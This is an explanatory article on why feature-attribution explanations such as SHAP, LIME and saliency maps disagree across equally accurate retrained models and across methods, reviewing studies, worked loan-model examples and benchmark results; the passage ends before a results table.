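Debt and missed payments tend to rise together, so a model can use them to predict repayment in more than one way. A bank that trains its loan model twice may therefore get two equally accurate models that rely on different features. Their explanations should then differ, even if the explanation method works perfectly. But explanations can also differ because the method is unreliable, and the main difficulty in studying retrained models is telling these two causes apart.

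### How equally accurate models come to differ

Suppose both features are on a scale where the average applicant scores 0 and a typical departure from the average is 1. Two linear models predict the probability of repayment from debt ($d$) and missed payments ($m$):

$$A = 0.60 - 0.20\,d - 0.05\,m \qquad\qquad B = 0.60 - 0.05\,d - 0.20\,m$$

Models A and B both output 0.35 for an applicant who scores 1 on each feature. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its coefficient times the applicant's distance from the average on that feature. The SHAP scores are therefore −0.20 for debt and −0.05 for missed payments in model A, and −0.05 for debt and −0.20 for missed payments in model B.

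The two predictions always differ by 0.15 times the gap between $d$ and $m$. If the features have a correlation of 0.98, that gap is typically about 0.2, and the predictions differ by about 0.03. It would take a lot of test data to show which model is better.

Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small tolerance of the best model's.

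Which of these models a bank ends up with depends partly on chance. Training a neural network starts from random weights and goes through the training examples in random order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. Any of these can change the final network.

Boosted trees, which are popular for tabular data, consist of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. The software often trains each tree on a random sample of rows. If two features are almost interchangeable, the sample can determine which one the first tree uses. That tree then captures much of the information the two features share, so the other feature has less to add.

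For two features with correlation $\rho$, an idealized calculation in *The Attribution Impossibility* gives an importance ratio of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, or about 5.3 when $\rho = 0.9$. In experiments at that correlation, the ratio was only about 2.0 for trees with one split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep. A random forest trains its trees independently, so the forest divides importance between the features more evenly as the number of trees grows.

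The same study trained 50 boosted-tree models to recognise breast cancer and ranked the features by their average SHAP importance. The perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei, which have a correlation of 0.98, swapped order in 48% of pairs of models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other measurements had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped in only 2% of pairs because one was clearly more important, so high correlation alone does not cause frequent swaps.

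Some of the swapping came from the data, since each model had its own split into training and test cases. The share of feature pairs that swapped in more than a tenth of comparisons fell from 37% to 23% when the models used the same split. No single ranking can be right for all these models, because one that puts perimeter above area is wrong for any model that relies more on area.

### An early warning from chest X-rays

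Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed showed in *Agree to Disagree* (2022) how much retraining could change the explanations of medical models. They repeatedly trained a network to detect oedema, a build-up of fluid, in chest X-rays, changing only details such as the random seed or the order of the training images. Its accuracy stayed at about 76%.

To compare two of these networks, they trained a simple classifier to tell which network an explanation came from. If the classifier is right a fraction $a$ of the time, the consistency of the pair is

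$$C = 1 - 2\,|a - 0.5|$$

This measure is 1 if the classifier can only guess and 0 if it is always right. It averaged 0.33 for SHAP explanations of the X-ray networks, which means the classifier was right about 83% of the time, and 0.17 for integrated gradients.

The study contrasts the 0.33 with 0.94 for support vector machines, an older kind of model, but the 0.94 comes from a different task, classifying handwritten digits. On that task, the neural networks' consistency ranged from 0 to 0.22, so the gap is even larger when both kinds of model are tested on the same data. Training a support vector machine has a single best solution, so a new seed or data order should produce nearly the same model. The 0.94 therefore suggests that SHAP's explanations match when the models match.

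The measure is very strict, however. If one network's scores for a single pixel were always slightly higher than the other's, a classifier could learn to tell the two networks apart every time. Consistency would then be 0, even if both networks' maps highlighted the same part of the lung and a radiologist saw no difference.

Watson and colleagues attributed the inconsistent explanations to the networks rather than the explanation methods. They found that consistency was only weakly related to standard measures of explanation quality, and that the middle layers of retrained networks differed considerably. But quality measures can be unreliable, and different middle layers do not prove that two networks rely on different inputs, because networks can compute the same outputs in different ways and SHAP depends only on the outputs.

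### Initial weights, data order and dropout

Ordinary retraining changes several sources of chance at once. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated these sources in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training 100 networks in each of four settings. In each of the first three settings, they varied one source: the initial weights, the order of the training data, or the units that dropout switched off. In the fourth, they varied all three.

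The study used a small network with two hidden layers on three tabular datasets, and ResNet-20, a convolutional network, on two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. From each group of 100 networks, it kept those whose accuracy was close to the best, using tolerances from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. It then compared explanations only where two networks predicted the same class for the same input.

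The explanations came from plain gradients, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, which hides parts of the input and records how the output changes. Apicella and colleagues measured the overlap between the explanations' top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features.

On the tabular data, explanations generally overlapped least when the networks' initial weights varied. Networks that differed only in data order or dropout had more similar explanations. Varying everything had about the same effect as varying the initial weights alone. These trends were consistent across the four explanation methods, so they are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one method.

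The sources of chance differed much less on images. Apicella and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks may learn similar basic visual patterns from any starting point. They also suggest that accidental overlap may be more likely on images, because the top 10% of a CIFAR-10 image contains about 307 values. This is less plausible, because two random selections of 10% share 10% of their members on average, however many values there are. The researchers did not try both kinds of network on the same data, so they cannot tell whether the network or the data made the difference.

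Larger Rashomon sets did not always show more disagreement. On tabular data, varying the initial weights usually produced the fewest networks within the accuracy tolerance, but those networks disagreed most in their predictions and explanations. On images, the overlap between explanations hardly changed as the tolerance widened to admit less accurate networks.

Every source of randomness that was held fixed had the same seed throughout, so the results for data order and dropout on each dataset come from a single set of initial weights. Different initial weights might have made the networks more sensitive to either one.

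### Thirty thousand small networks

The largest test of what affects explanations is in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023), which used an existing collection of 30,000 networks for each of four image datasets. The networks had the same design and seed but different learning rates, activation functions, dropout rates, training algorithms and other training settings.

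They examined whether a setting that greatly changes a network's prediction for an image also greatly changes its saliency map. To measure the difference between two predictions or two maps, $a$ and $b$, they used

$$D(a,b) = 2\left(1 - e^{-\gamma\|a-b\|^2}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the scale. The result is 0 for identical predictions or maps and approaches 2 as they move apart. For each setting, they calculated its effect on the predictions and its effect on the maps, then correlated the two.

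The maps from gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM had correlations of at most about 0.5. The study also included an "explanation" that copies the prediction as an ideal for comparison, and its correlation is 1.

A training setting can change a map by changing the prediction that the map explains. It can also change the map without changing the prediction. To separate these effects, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions among the networks, recomputed the maps for them and calculated the correlations again. They attributed any remaining correlation to influence that bypasses the prediction, and the drop in correlation to influence through the prediction. They describe this as an approximation.

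For gradients and integrated gradients, the overall correlation generally rose with accuracy, but the share that ran through the prediction fell further below the ideal. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, most of the influence bypassed the prediction. By this measure, explanations were worst for the most accurate networks, which people would be most likely to use.

However, an explanation that only copies the prediction is a questionable ideal. Models A and B both give the applicant 0.35 but for different reasons, so faithful explanations of them should differ. The test would count that difference as influence that bypasses the prediction. As networks become more accurate, their predictions become more alike, so differences in their reasons make up more of the variation between maps. The worse result for accurate networks is therefore expected if the maps are unfaithful, but also if they are faithful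 and the networks have different reasons.

A training setting can affect a saliency map without acting through the prediction, but only by changing the network's weights, because the software computes the map from the trained network.

The networks were also tiny, with three convolutional layers and 4,970 parameters each, so the results may not carry over to the much larger networks in use today. Even the top 1% classified only 50% to 57% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 86% for the ResNet-20 networks that Apicella and colleagues trained. On handwritten digits, the best reached 97% to 98%.

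### Trees and linear models

A bank might also replace its boosted trees with logistic regression, a linear model that is easier to audit. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) measured how much such a switch changes the explanations. The study trained five kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets: three versions of boosted trees (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), random forests and logistic regression. Average accuracy was 79.2% for logistic regression and between 81.8% and 82.7% for the others.

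The study compared SHAP explanations only for cases where all five models predicted the same label, which was 68% of test cases on average. Comparing the explanations for each of the ten possible pairs of models gave 93,510 comparisons in total.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two versions of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Boosted trees and a random forest | 0.59 to 0.61 |
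| Any tree model and logistic regression | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The mean correlation was 0.676 for all pairs of tree models and 0.415 for pairs of a tree model and logistic regression. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of comparisons, and at least one of the top three features differed in 76.8%.

These differences could affect an audit for discrimination. XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income levels for 200 people, but XGBoost's main reasons were typically marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex among the top reasons would flag only the logistic regression. But the relationship column in this dataset includes the values "husband" and "wife", so XGBoost may be using sex indirectly.

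Tree models and linear models can make predictions for different reasons because a tree can let the effect of one feature depend on another. For example, education might raise income more for people with long experience. Plain logistic regression gives each feature a fixed weight, so it cannot represent such an interaction. Thackshanaramana argues that more data will not remove this difference if the real relationship contains interactions, and that the difference disappears if it contains none. The second claim is too strong, because a tree can also fit a curve in a single feature where a straight line cannot, such as a risk that is high for the youngest and oldest people.

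### How much of the gap comes from the test

In this study, two models' predictions count as the same if their labels match. Repayment probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 can both mean "will repay". SHAP scores sum to the difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction, so if both models average 0.60, the first model's scores would sum to −0.09 and the second's to +0.39. There is little reason to expect those explanations to match, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the predicted probabilities.

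The study also used TreeSHAP for the tree models and Kernel SHAP for logistic regression, so every comparison between a tree model and logistic regression also compared two tools. Sampling noise was too small to explain the gap, since Kernel SHAP's variance was 0.007 between runs, compared with 0.145 between models. But the tools can also differ systematically, because TreeSHAP can fill in absent features using row counts stored in the trees, while Kernel SHAP uses background data.

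A smaller test on five datasets used LIME for every model. The mean correlation was 0.658 between tree models and 0.580 between tree models and logistic regression, a gap of 0.078, compared with 0.261 with SHAP. Some of the original gap may come from the use of different SHAP tools. But LIME approximates every model with a linear one, which probably hides some real differences. The size of the gap is therefore uncertain, though its direction is well supported.

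A further experiment was meant to rule out chance in training as the reason XGBoost and logistic regression explanations differ. It compared two XGBoost models trained and tested on the same data with different random seeds. Their explanations had a correlation of 1.000 every time, while the correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression explanations averaged 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation between training runs explains none of the difference.

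The perfect match probably arose because training involved no randomness. The study reports using default settings, and by default XGBoost trains every tree on all the rows and features, so changing the seed has no effect. *The Attribution Impossibility* also describes training on all the rows as deterministic. The two models were therefore almost certainly identical, so the experiment could not have detected any effect of chance. When the breast cancer models used random samples of 80% of the rows, retraining did change the order of some features.

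A stability test can easily retrain the same model by mistake. *The Attribution Impossibility* includes example code for checking stability that changes only the seed of a default XGBoost model, so it would probably train the same model 25 times. Anyone running such a test should first check that the retrained models' predictions differ at least slightly.

Training a neural network does involve random steps, and another of Thackshanaramana's experiments shows their effect. Explanations from pairs of neural networks had a mean correlation of 0.552, and 34.4% of comparisons fell below 0.5. For pairs of models of different kinds, the mean correlations ranged from 0.509 to 0.525, and 40% to 49% of comparisons fell below 0.5. Retraining a neural network therefore changed its explanations almost as much as switching to another kind of model.

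### Scoring the reliability of an explanation

Thackshanaramana also proposes a way to identify the predictions whose explanations depend most on the choice of model. The reliability score for an input $x$ is the average rank correlation between the explanations from $k$ models that predict the same label:

$$R(x) = \frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\big(e_i(x),\,e_j(x)\big)$$

Here $e_i(x)$ is the list of scores for model $i$. Under the study's thresholds, an explanation is stable enough to report if $R$ is above 0.7 and tentative if $R$ is between 0.5 and 0.7. Below 0.5, no single model's explanation should count as definitive.

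To test the score, the study computed it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with a score above 0.7 but in only 34.1% of cases with a score below 0.5. The score therefore helps predict whether another model would produce a similar explanation.

These percentages may be too optimistic for a new application, because the study set and tested its thresholds on the same data, as Thackshanaramana acknowledges. The result may also depend on which model is left out, since four tree models could agree closely with one another but all differ from logistic regression.

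The study's worked example is also inconsistent. It reports a correlation of 0.30 between two explanations for a criminal defendant, but the rankings it lists for six features give about 0.66.

An explanation can have a low score and still be correct about the model in use. If the bank used model A to refuse an applicant, her debt lowered the prediction most, even though the main reason would have been different under model B. Computing the score also requires several trained models, and a bank may have kept only one.

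### Is the method unreliable, or do the models differ?

Some of the variation comes from the models. *The Attribution Impossibility* separated this variation from SHAP's own noise for neural networks trained on the breast cancer data. Repeated runs of Kernel SHAP on one network never changed the ranking of perimeter and area, but the ranking changed in 40% of comparisons between retrained networks.

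Hwang and colleagues varied the model's seed and SHAP's background data separately. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on their smaller datasets, while redrawing the background data changed them more on the larger ones. A researcher therefore needs to know how much the explanation of one model varies between runs before attributing a difference between explanations to the models.

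Exact SHAP scores contain no such noise. If two models' scores differ for the same input and background, the models must give different outputs for at least some of the rows that SHAP constructs. Similarly, if their plain gradients differ, the models have different slopes at that input.

But a real difference between models can have little practical importance. To calculate debt's score, SHAP combines the applicant's debt with other people's missed payments. That can produce a row with high debt ($d = 1$) and few missed payments ($m = -1$), for which model A predicts 0.45 and model B predicts 0.75. If the two features have a correlation of 0.98, the bank will probably never have such an applicant. SHAP's explanations would then be correct about both models but emphasize a difference that hardly affects real applicants.

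The most direct way to choose between the two readings is to change a feature and see how each model responds. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) did this with models that predict house prices and wine quality. They trained 85 models on each dataset and kept those whose mean squared error was within 15% of the best. This left 16 boosted-tree models for house prices, and 27 boosted-tree, random-forest and similar models for wine.

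When two models' explanations had different top features, the researchers shifted each of those features by a fixed amount. If the explanations reflect real differences between the models, each model should respond more strongly to its own top feature than the other model does. For SHAP, this prediction failed in 76% of the disagreements on house prices and 66% on wine. For LIME, it failed in 72% of the disagreements on house prices, and wine had too few disagreements to test.

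These failure rates are close to the 75% expected by chance. The test requires two comparisons to come out right, and if each were a coin flip, both would do so only 25% of the time. Spieker and colleagues suspect that differences between the explanations of equally good models are often artefacts of the explanation method.

The explanations did better on a coarser test. On house prices, shifting a model's top-ranked feature changed its prediction more than shifting its bottom-ranked feature in 94% of cases for both SHAP and LIME. On wine, this held in 74% of cases for SHAP and 80% for LIME. Both methods therefore usually separated important features from unimportant ones, although their ranking of the leading features was unreliable.

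This is the best evidence against taking such differences at face value, but it covers only 50 test inputs per dataset, and SHAP's top features differed in only 10% to 12% of the comparisons between models. A small shift also measures something different from a SHAP score, as in the earlier example of a curve that flattens out, so some failures may come from this mismatch rather than from an error in SHAP.

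Agreement between explanations can also be hard to interpret. LIME ranked the same feature highest for nearly every input and every model trained on the wine data. That feature may really dominate all the models, or LIME's linear approximation may hide the differences between them.

The studies indicate that retraining produces models that rely on different features, especially when features are correlated or the model is a neural network. But a different top feature in one pair of explanations is weak evidence that the two models differ in this way, unless the result is repeatable and the models also respond differently when that feature changes.

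### Explaining one model or the whole set

How much these differences between models matter depends on what the explanation is for. An applicant refused because of a model's prediction needs an explanation of that prediction, and explanations of other models are irrelevant to her. But for a medical researcher who wants to know which measurements are related to cancer, one model's ranking is a poor guide if equally accurate models rank the measurements differently.

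*The Attribution Impossibility* recommends averaging the SHAP importances of many retrained models for the second purpose, and treating features as tied if the average cannot separate them. This can take many models. For perimeter and area in the breast cancer data, two single models ranked the features in opposite orders about 45% of the time. Averages of 10 models did no better, and averages of 25 still disagreed 30% of the time. The rate fell to zero with averages of 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so those averages were probably all the same. Apicella and colleagues advise reporting the spread between models alongside any average, because an average alone hides their disagreement.

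Averaging explanations can also misrepresent an individual decision. For the applicant who got 0.35 from both models, the average gives debt and missed payments −0.125 each, which is wrong for both models. Adding the two scores within each explanation works better here, because the total is −0.25 in both models. The bank could report that total truthfully whichever model it used, but the applicant would not learn from it whether paying off debt or avoiding missed payments would help her more.

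## Different methods applied to the same prediction

Two explanations of one prediction can also differ because they come from different methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always use more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 often get explanations that disagree. Besides comparing the top features and their signs, 16 of them check the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

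### How much six methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement between all 15 pairs of six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Repeated runs of a single method can also disagree, as Hwang and colleagues showed, so Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for each method's explanations to stabilize.

| Data | What the model predicts | Features | Models |
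|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 defendants | High or low risk of reoffending | 7 | Logistic regression, neural network, two kinds of tree model |
| German Credit, 1,000 applicants | High or low risk of default | 20 | The same four |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences | Topic | Words | A recurrent neural network |
| ImageNet | Object in the photograph | Pixels or regions | ResNet-18 |

Four of the six measures compare the top features of two explanations. The least strict looks only at how many of these features the explanations share, while the strictest also requires the shared features to match in rank and sign. The other two measures are Spearman correlation and the proportion of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

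On COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs, such as the gradient and integrated gradients, consistently disagreed. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for some defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to rank features in opposite orders.

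The overlap between top-five lists looked better, but COMPAS has only seven features, so any two lists of five share at least three. Two random lists share 71% of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues count anything below 75% as substantial disagreement, so on this dataset the measure barely distinguishes agreement from chance.

Disagreement was greater on the news sentences, where the comparison covered the top 11 of about 44 words. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top words had the same rank in both lists. However, this measure is strict. If one method puts a new word first and otherwise keeps the other's order, the lists share ten of their eleven words, but the score is zero because each shared word has moved down one place. The same lists would score 0.83 on a measure in the paper's appendix that gives partial credit for nearby ranks. Rank correlations were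 also low, averaging 0.273 between LIME and the other methods and 0.113 between Kernel SHAP and the others.

On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP scored whole regions that followed the outlines of objects, and their rank correlation was 0.90. The correlation was only 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. The other pairs of gradient-based methods also disagreed strongly. A photograph usually has only a few outlined regions, often with clear differences in importance, so methods can agree on their order much more easily than on the order of thousands of pixels.

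### Slopes and shares

The methods form two groups on COMPAS because of their formulas. For a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad both give a feature's coefficient, or slope. Integrated gradients and SHAP multiply that coefficient by the feature's distance from a baseline or average, which gives the feature's share of the difference between the prediction and the baseline or average prediction. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients is the same as gradient times input.

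In the linear loan model used earlier, $0.60 - 0.20\,d - 0.05\,m$, the slopes are −0.20 for debt and −0.05 for missed payments, so debt ranks first. But for an applicant with nearly average debt ($d = 0.1$) and many missed payments ($m = 2$), the shares are −0.02 for debt and −0.10 for missed payments, which reverses the ranking. Both explanations are exactly right, because one more unit of debt would lower her score more than one more unit of missed payments, but her missed payments are the main reason her score is below average.

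Two explanations can give the same feature opposite signs and both be correct. If an applicant has never been bankrupt, a bankruptcy would raise her chance of denial, so the slope is positive, but not having one lowers her chance compared with the average applicant, so the share is negative. The interviewee who saw opposite signs for bankruptcy thought one of the explanations made the prediction untrustworthy, but both could be correct for this reason.

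Krishna and colleagues found that explanation methods disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression, and suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly. That may partly explain the disagreement, but methods that measure slopes would disagree with methods that assign shares of the prediction even for the simplest model.

### Five choices behind the scores

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements to five choices that a method makes and its users rarely see.

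| Choice | Question it answers | Methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What does it mean for a feature to be absent? | SHAP |
| Reference | What is the input compared with? | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP |
| Path | Which route leads from the reference to the input? | Integrated gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count as nearby? | LIME, occlusion |
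| Conservation rule | What does the method pass back through the network? | LRP, DeepLIFT |

Several of these choices matter even for the earlier example of $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1).

| Method | Setting | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | None | 1 | 1 |
| Occlusion | Replace one feature at a time with 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LIME, hiding features by setting them to 0 | Very narrow neighbourhood | 1 | 1 |
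| LIME, hiding features by setting them to 0 | All four combinations count equally | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | Baseline (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SHAP | Baseline (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The reference affects SHAP here just as it affected integrated gradients. With a reference of (0, 0), whichever feature SHAP fills in second gets the whole increase of 1, so each feature averages 0.5 over the two orders. With a reference of (0, 1), only $x_1$ has to change, so it gets all the credit.

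The two LIME rows differ because of the **perturbation distribution**. A narrow neighbourhood gives almost no weight to the case where both features are hidden, so the line is fitted almost entirely to the original input and the two cases with one feature hidden. Hiding either feature alone lowers the output by 1. Equal weights make the case with both features hidden count as much as the others, and because hiding both also lowers the output by only 1, the slopes are halved.

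The **path** from the baseline to the input can affect the attributions even if the methods share a baseline and both satisfy completeness. For $f = x_1^2 x_2$ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), SHAP gives each feature 0.5. Integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$, because it moves both features together and the output is more sensitive to $x_1$ along that path. SHAP switches one feature at a time from 0 to 1, so it evaluates $f$ only at points where each feature is 0 or 1.

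The choice of **value function** can affect SHAP's results when features are correlated. Suppose a model's output equals debt, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and missed payments always have the same value as debt. For an applicant with a 1 on both, the output is 0.5 above average. One version of SHAP fills in absent features independently of the known ones, and gives debt 0.5 and missed payments 0. Another version fills them in based on what the known features imply. Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses missed payments.

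The two versions of TreeSHAP do not always differ much in practice. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each method's explanations into curves, uses the curves to make predictions and scores those predictions. The two versions scored 0.814 and 0.813 for one family of tree models, and 0.857 and 0.859 for another. But the curves average over many people, so explanations of individual predictions could still differ.

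A **conservation rule** determines how a method such as LRP divides credit within the network. Suppose a unit receives contributions of +3 and −1 and has 2 points of credit to pass back. Dividing the credit in proportion to the contributions gives 3 and −1. Giving credit only to positive contributions yields 2 and 0. Both results add up to 2, but only the first shows that one contribution counted against the output.

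Because of these choices, Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, since the methods answer different questions. They want researchers to report the choices alongside the scores. This is a good reply to the claim that disagreement proves an error, but disagreement sometimes does prove one. TreeSHAP and Kernel SHAP can both be used to calculate the same Shapley values with the same background data, and if their scores then differ by more than rounding, at least one is inaccurate. The reply also helps only users who know which question they need answered.

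### How data scientists choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues ran a second study to find out what users do. It had 25 participants, 13 from universities and 12 from industry. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations of the neural network's COMPAS predictions, with scores for all seven features, and said how far the explanations in each pair agreed and which one they would rely on.

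In 68% of responses, participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. This figure does not measure how common disagreement is, because the researchers selected the cases. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the selection. According to the main text, they chose pairs with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the case with the highest rank correlation for each pair of methods, which would favour agreement.

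When explanations conflicted, participants picked Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was an option and gradient times input only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they answered "it depends". Their reasons for choosing a method fell mainly into three groups:

- The method had better theory behind it or came from a more recent paper (33%).
- The explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

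Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky because explanations are most valuable when a model relies on something unexpected. Someone choosing this way would have rejected the explanation that showed that the newsgroup classifier relied on message headers.

The paper also reports that, of the 14 respondents who said they encounter disagreements at work, 12 (86%) resolve them with ad hoc rules or do not know how to resolve them. Seven of the 12 relied on personal rules, such as using their favourite method, and five had no clear way of deciding. The other two respondents proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model.

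### Whether users can foresee disagreement

The formulas predict which methods will tend to agree on a nearly linear model, but how much the methods disagree also depends on the data. Minyeong Kim compared SHAP, LIME and two methods that plot a feature's average effect, using three datasets and four kinds of model. The rank correlation between SHAP and LIME was as high as 0.92 on Heart Disease (270 patients) and as low as −0.47 on Adult Census (48,842 people). SHAP agreed more consistently with partial dependence plots, one of the two plotting methods, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.90.

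LIME was also unstable on the census data, where its top-three lists had a Jaccard index of 0.52. But random noise pulls a correlation towards zero, so instability alone cannot explain the correlation of −0.47, and the two methods must have differed systematically.

One possible cause is that LIME measures slopes while SHAP measures shares. Suppose a rare trait, found in 1% of people, raises a linear model's output by 0.5, and a common one, found in 50%, raises it by 0.1. For someone with neither trait, LIME compares having the trait with not having it, so the sizes of its scores are about 0.5 and 0.1. SHAP multiplies each effect by the trait's frequency, which gives 0.005 and 0.05, so the two methods rank the traits in opposite order. The original Heart Disease and Adult Census tables have 13 and 14 columns, but software often converts a category such as occupation into many yes-or-no columns.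 With dozens of rare categories, these reversals could produce a negative correlation.

Other results also suggest that the number of features and the correlation between them affect explanations. Alkhonini and Fkih (2026) tested five methods on artificial data with known correct explanations. Correlation between features affected the quality of explanations more than the choice of method did, and quality fell as the number of features grew, especially for LIME. Kim found that adding one artificial feature with a correlation of 0.9 moved SHAP's top feature on the heart data to seventh place. By contrast, Krishna and colleagues found that overall disagreement did not change drastically across datasets with 7 to 128 features, though LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed with the other methods much less on the largest dataset.

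Methods can also respond differently to the same change in the data. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* sorted ages into bands and measured how much age's share of the total score changed. With three bands of equal width, SHAP's median change was about 5% of the total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. With five or more bands, LIME's change was no larger than its variation between runs. The top three features stayed the same throughout, so a user who looked only at those would not have noticed the difference between the methods.

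A user can therefore often predict that two methods will disagree, for example when one reports slopes and the other reports shares, or when features are strongly correlated. Predicting which features will change rank is harder, because it requires knowing the model behaviour that the explanation was supposed to reveal.

### Rankings of models and methods

The choice of method can change which model has the most stable explanations. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, compared three networks that read chest X-rays with an AUC above 99%, using two methods related to Grad-CAM. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3's explanations were the most stable, with an overlap of 0.777. With Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3's score was 17.3% lower, and DenseNet201's explanations were the most stable.

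The paper argues that a claim about a model's stability is invalid unless it holds across several explanation methods or specifies the one used. Specifying the method is easy, and the paper asks that regulatory submissions do so. If a hospital chose InceptionV3 for its stable explanations but then displayed Grad-CAM++ maps, it would have chosen the wrong network by its own standard.

Benchmarks that try to identify the best explanation method also disagree. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues tabulated 18 earlier studies of image explanations and found contradictory conclusions, for example about Grad-CAM. None used more than six measures. Their own benchmark compares 17 methods on 20 measures, using photographs, medical scans and three-dimensional shapes.

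The measures often conflicted. On images, guided backpropagation ranked first of the 17 methods on two measures of faithfulness and last on another. Klein and colleagues tested how often the measures agreed on a method's rank significantly better than random rankings would. The faithfulness measures did so in only 44% of cases on average, and the robustness measures in 40%. A researcher who uses only one or two measures can therefore reach almost any conclusion about some methods.

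Klein and colleagues recommend GradientSHAP (also called Expected Gradients) as a starting point because it consistently ranked near the top for faithfulness and robustness. This was truer for images than for 3D point clouds, where its average faithfulness rank was 8.0 out of 14. GradientSHAP was also one of the methods whose explanations barely changed depending on whether a watermark had been a clue in training, so a good average rank does not guarantee that it will reveal a shortcut.

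They found that rankings mostly carry over from one network design to another, though Grad-CAM and its relatives are among the exceptions. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and on two transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. The transformers have the same basic design, but CLIP was trained to match images to captions. The table gives the methods with the best average rank over six measures.

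| Network | Overall | ImageNet photographs | CT scans | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM (2.67) | Gradient and Blur IG (4.83) | Gradient (3.83) |
| ViT-Base | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM (2.17) | Grad-CAM (4.00) | Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad (3.67) |
| CLIP | Occlusion | SmoothGrad (2.83) | Grad-CAM (4.22) | Occlusion (4.00) |

Some of these changes may be due to chance. If six unrelated measures ranked 11 methods at random, about 95% of the average ranks would fall between 3.5 and 8.5, and 32 of the 33 average ranks for ultrasound are in that range. The results for ImageNet are more convincing, since Grad-CAM's average ranks of 2.67 and 2.17 are well outside the range, and it drops to 6.17 on CLIP.

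One of the robustness results may also be an artefact of the measurement. Occlusion's explanations of ResNet-50 had a sensitivity of exactly zero to small changes in the input. Kowsar and colleagues attribute this to Occlusion's fixed sliding window, but the window was also fixed for the transformers, where the sensitivity was 0.467 and 0.494.

The two benchmarks conflict partly because they differ in scale. Klein and colleagues combine many measures and datasets, which evens out local differences, while Kowsar and colleagues look at one type of image at a time, where both real differences and noise are larger. A user with a particular network and task would do better to test a few methods on that network than to rely on either benchmark's overall winner.

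### Combining several explanations

A user can apply several methods and look for features on which they agree. In *XALIGN* (2026), TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME showed similar patterns for the loan's duration and amount in the German Credit data, but sometimes contradicted each other for particular ranges of a feature's values. *XALIGN* treats agreement as evidence that a finding is not an artefact of one technique. But the two SHAP tools estimate closely related quantities, so their agreement mostly confirms the calculation, and only LIME is a reasonably separate check.

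Another option is to merge the explanations by averaging scores or by voting. In a Borda count, for example, each method gives a feature points according to its rank, and the totals determine the final order. Voting works well if every method's ranking $\pi$ is a noisy version of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls as the distance $d$ between them grows:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)}$$

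If $\gamma = 1$, a ranking at distance 1 is 37% as likely as the correct one, and one at distance 2 is 14% as likely. Errors then scatter around the correct ranking and tend to cancel out.

Xu, Anguita and colleagues, in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), tested this with ten methods that ranked patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They merged either all ten explanations or only a top group whose distances from the merged ranking fitted the formula. They then masked the 20 highest-ranked patches and measured how well the network still classified the images. Lower scores are better, because masking important patches should do more damage. These are the results for ResNet-18:

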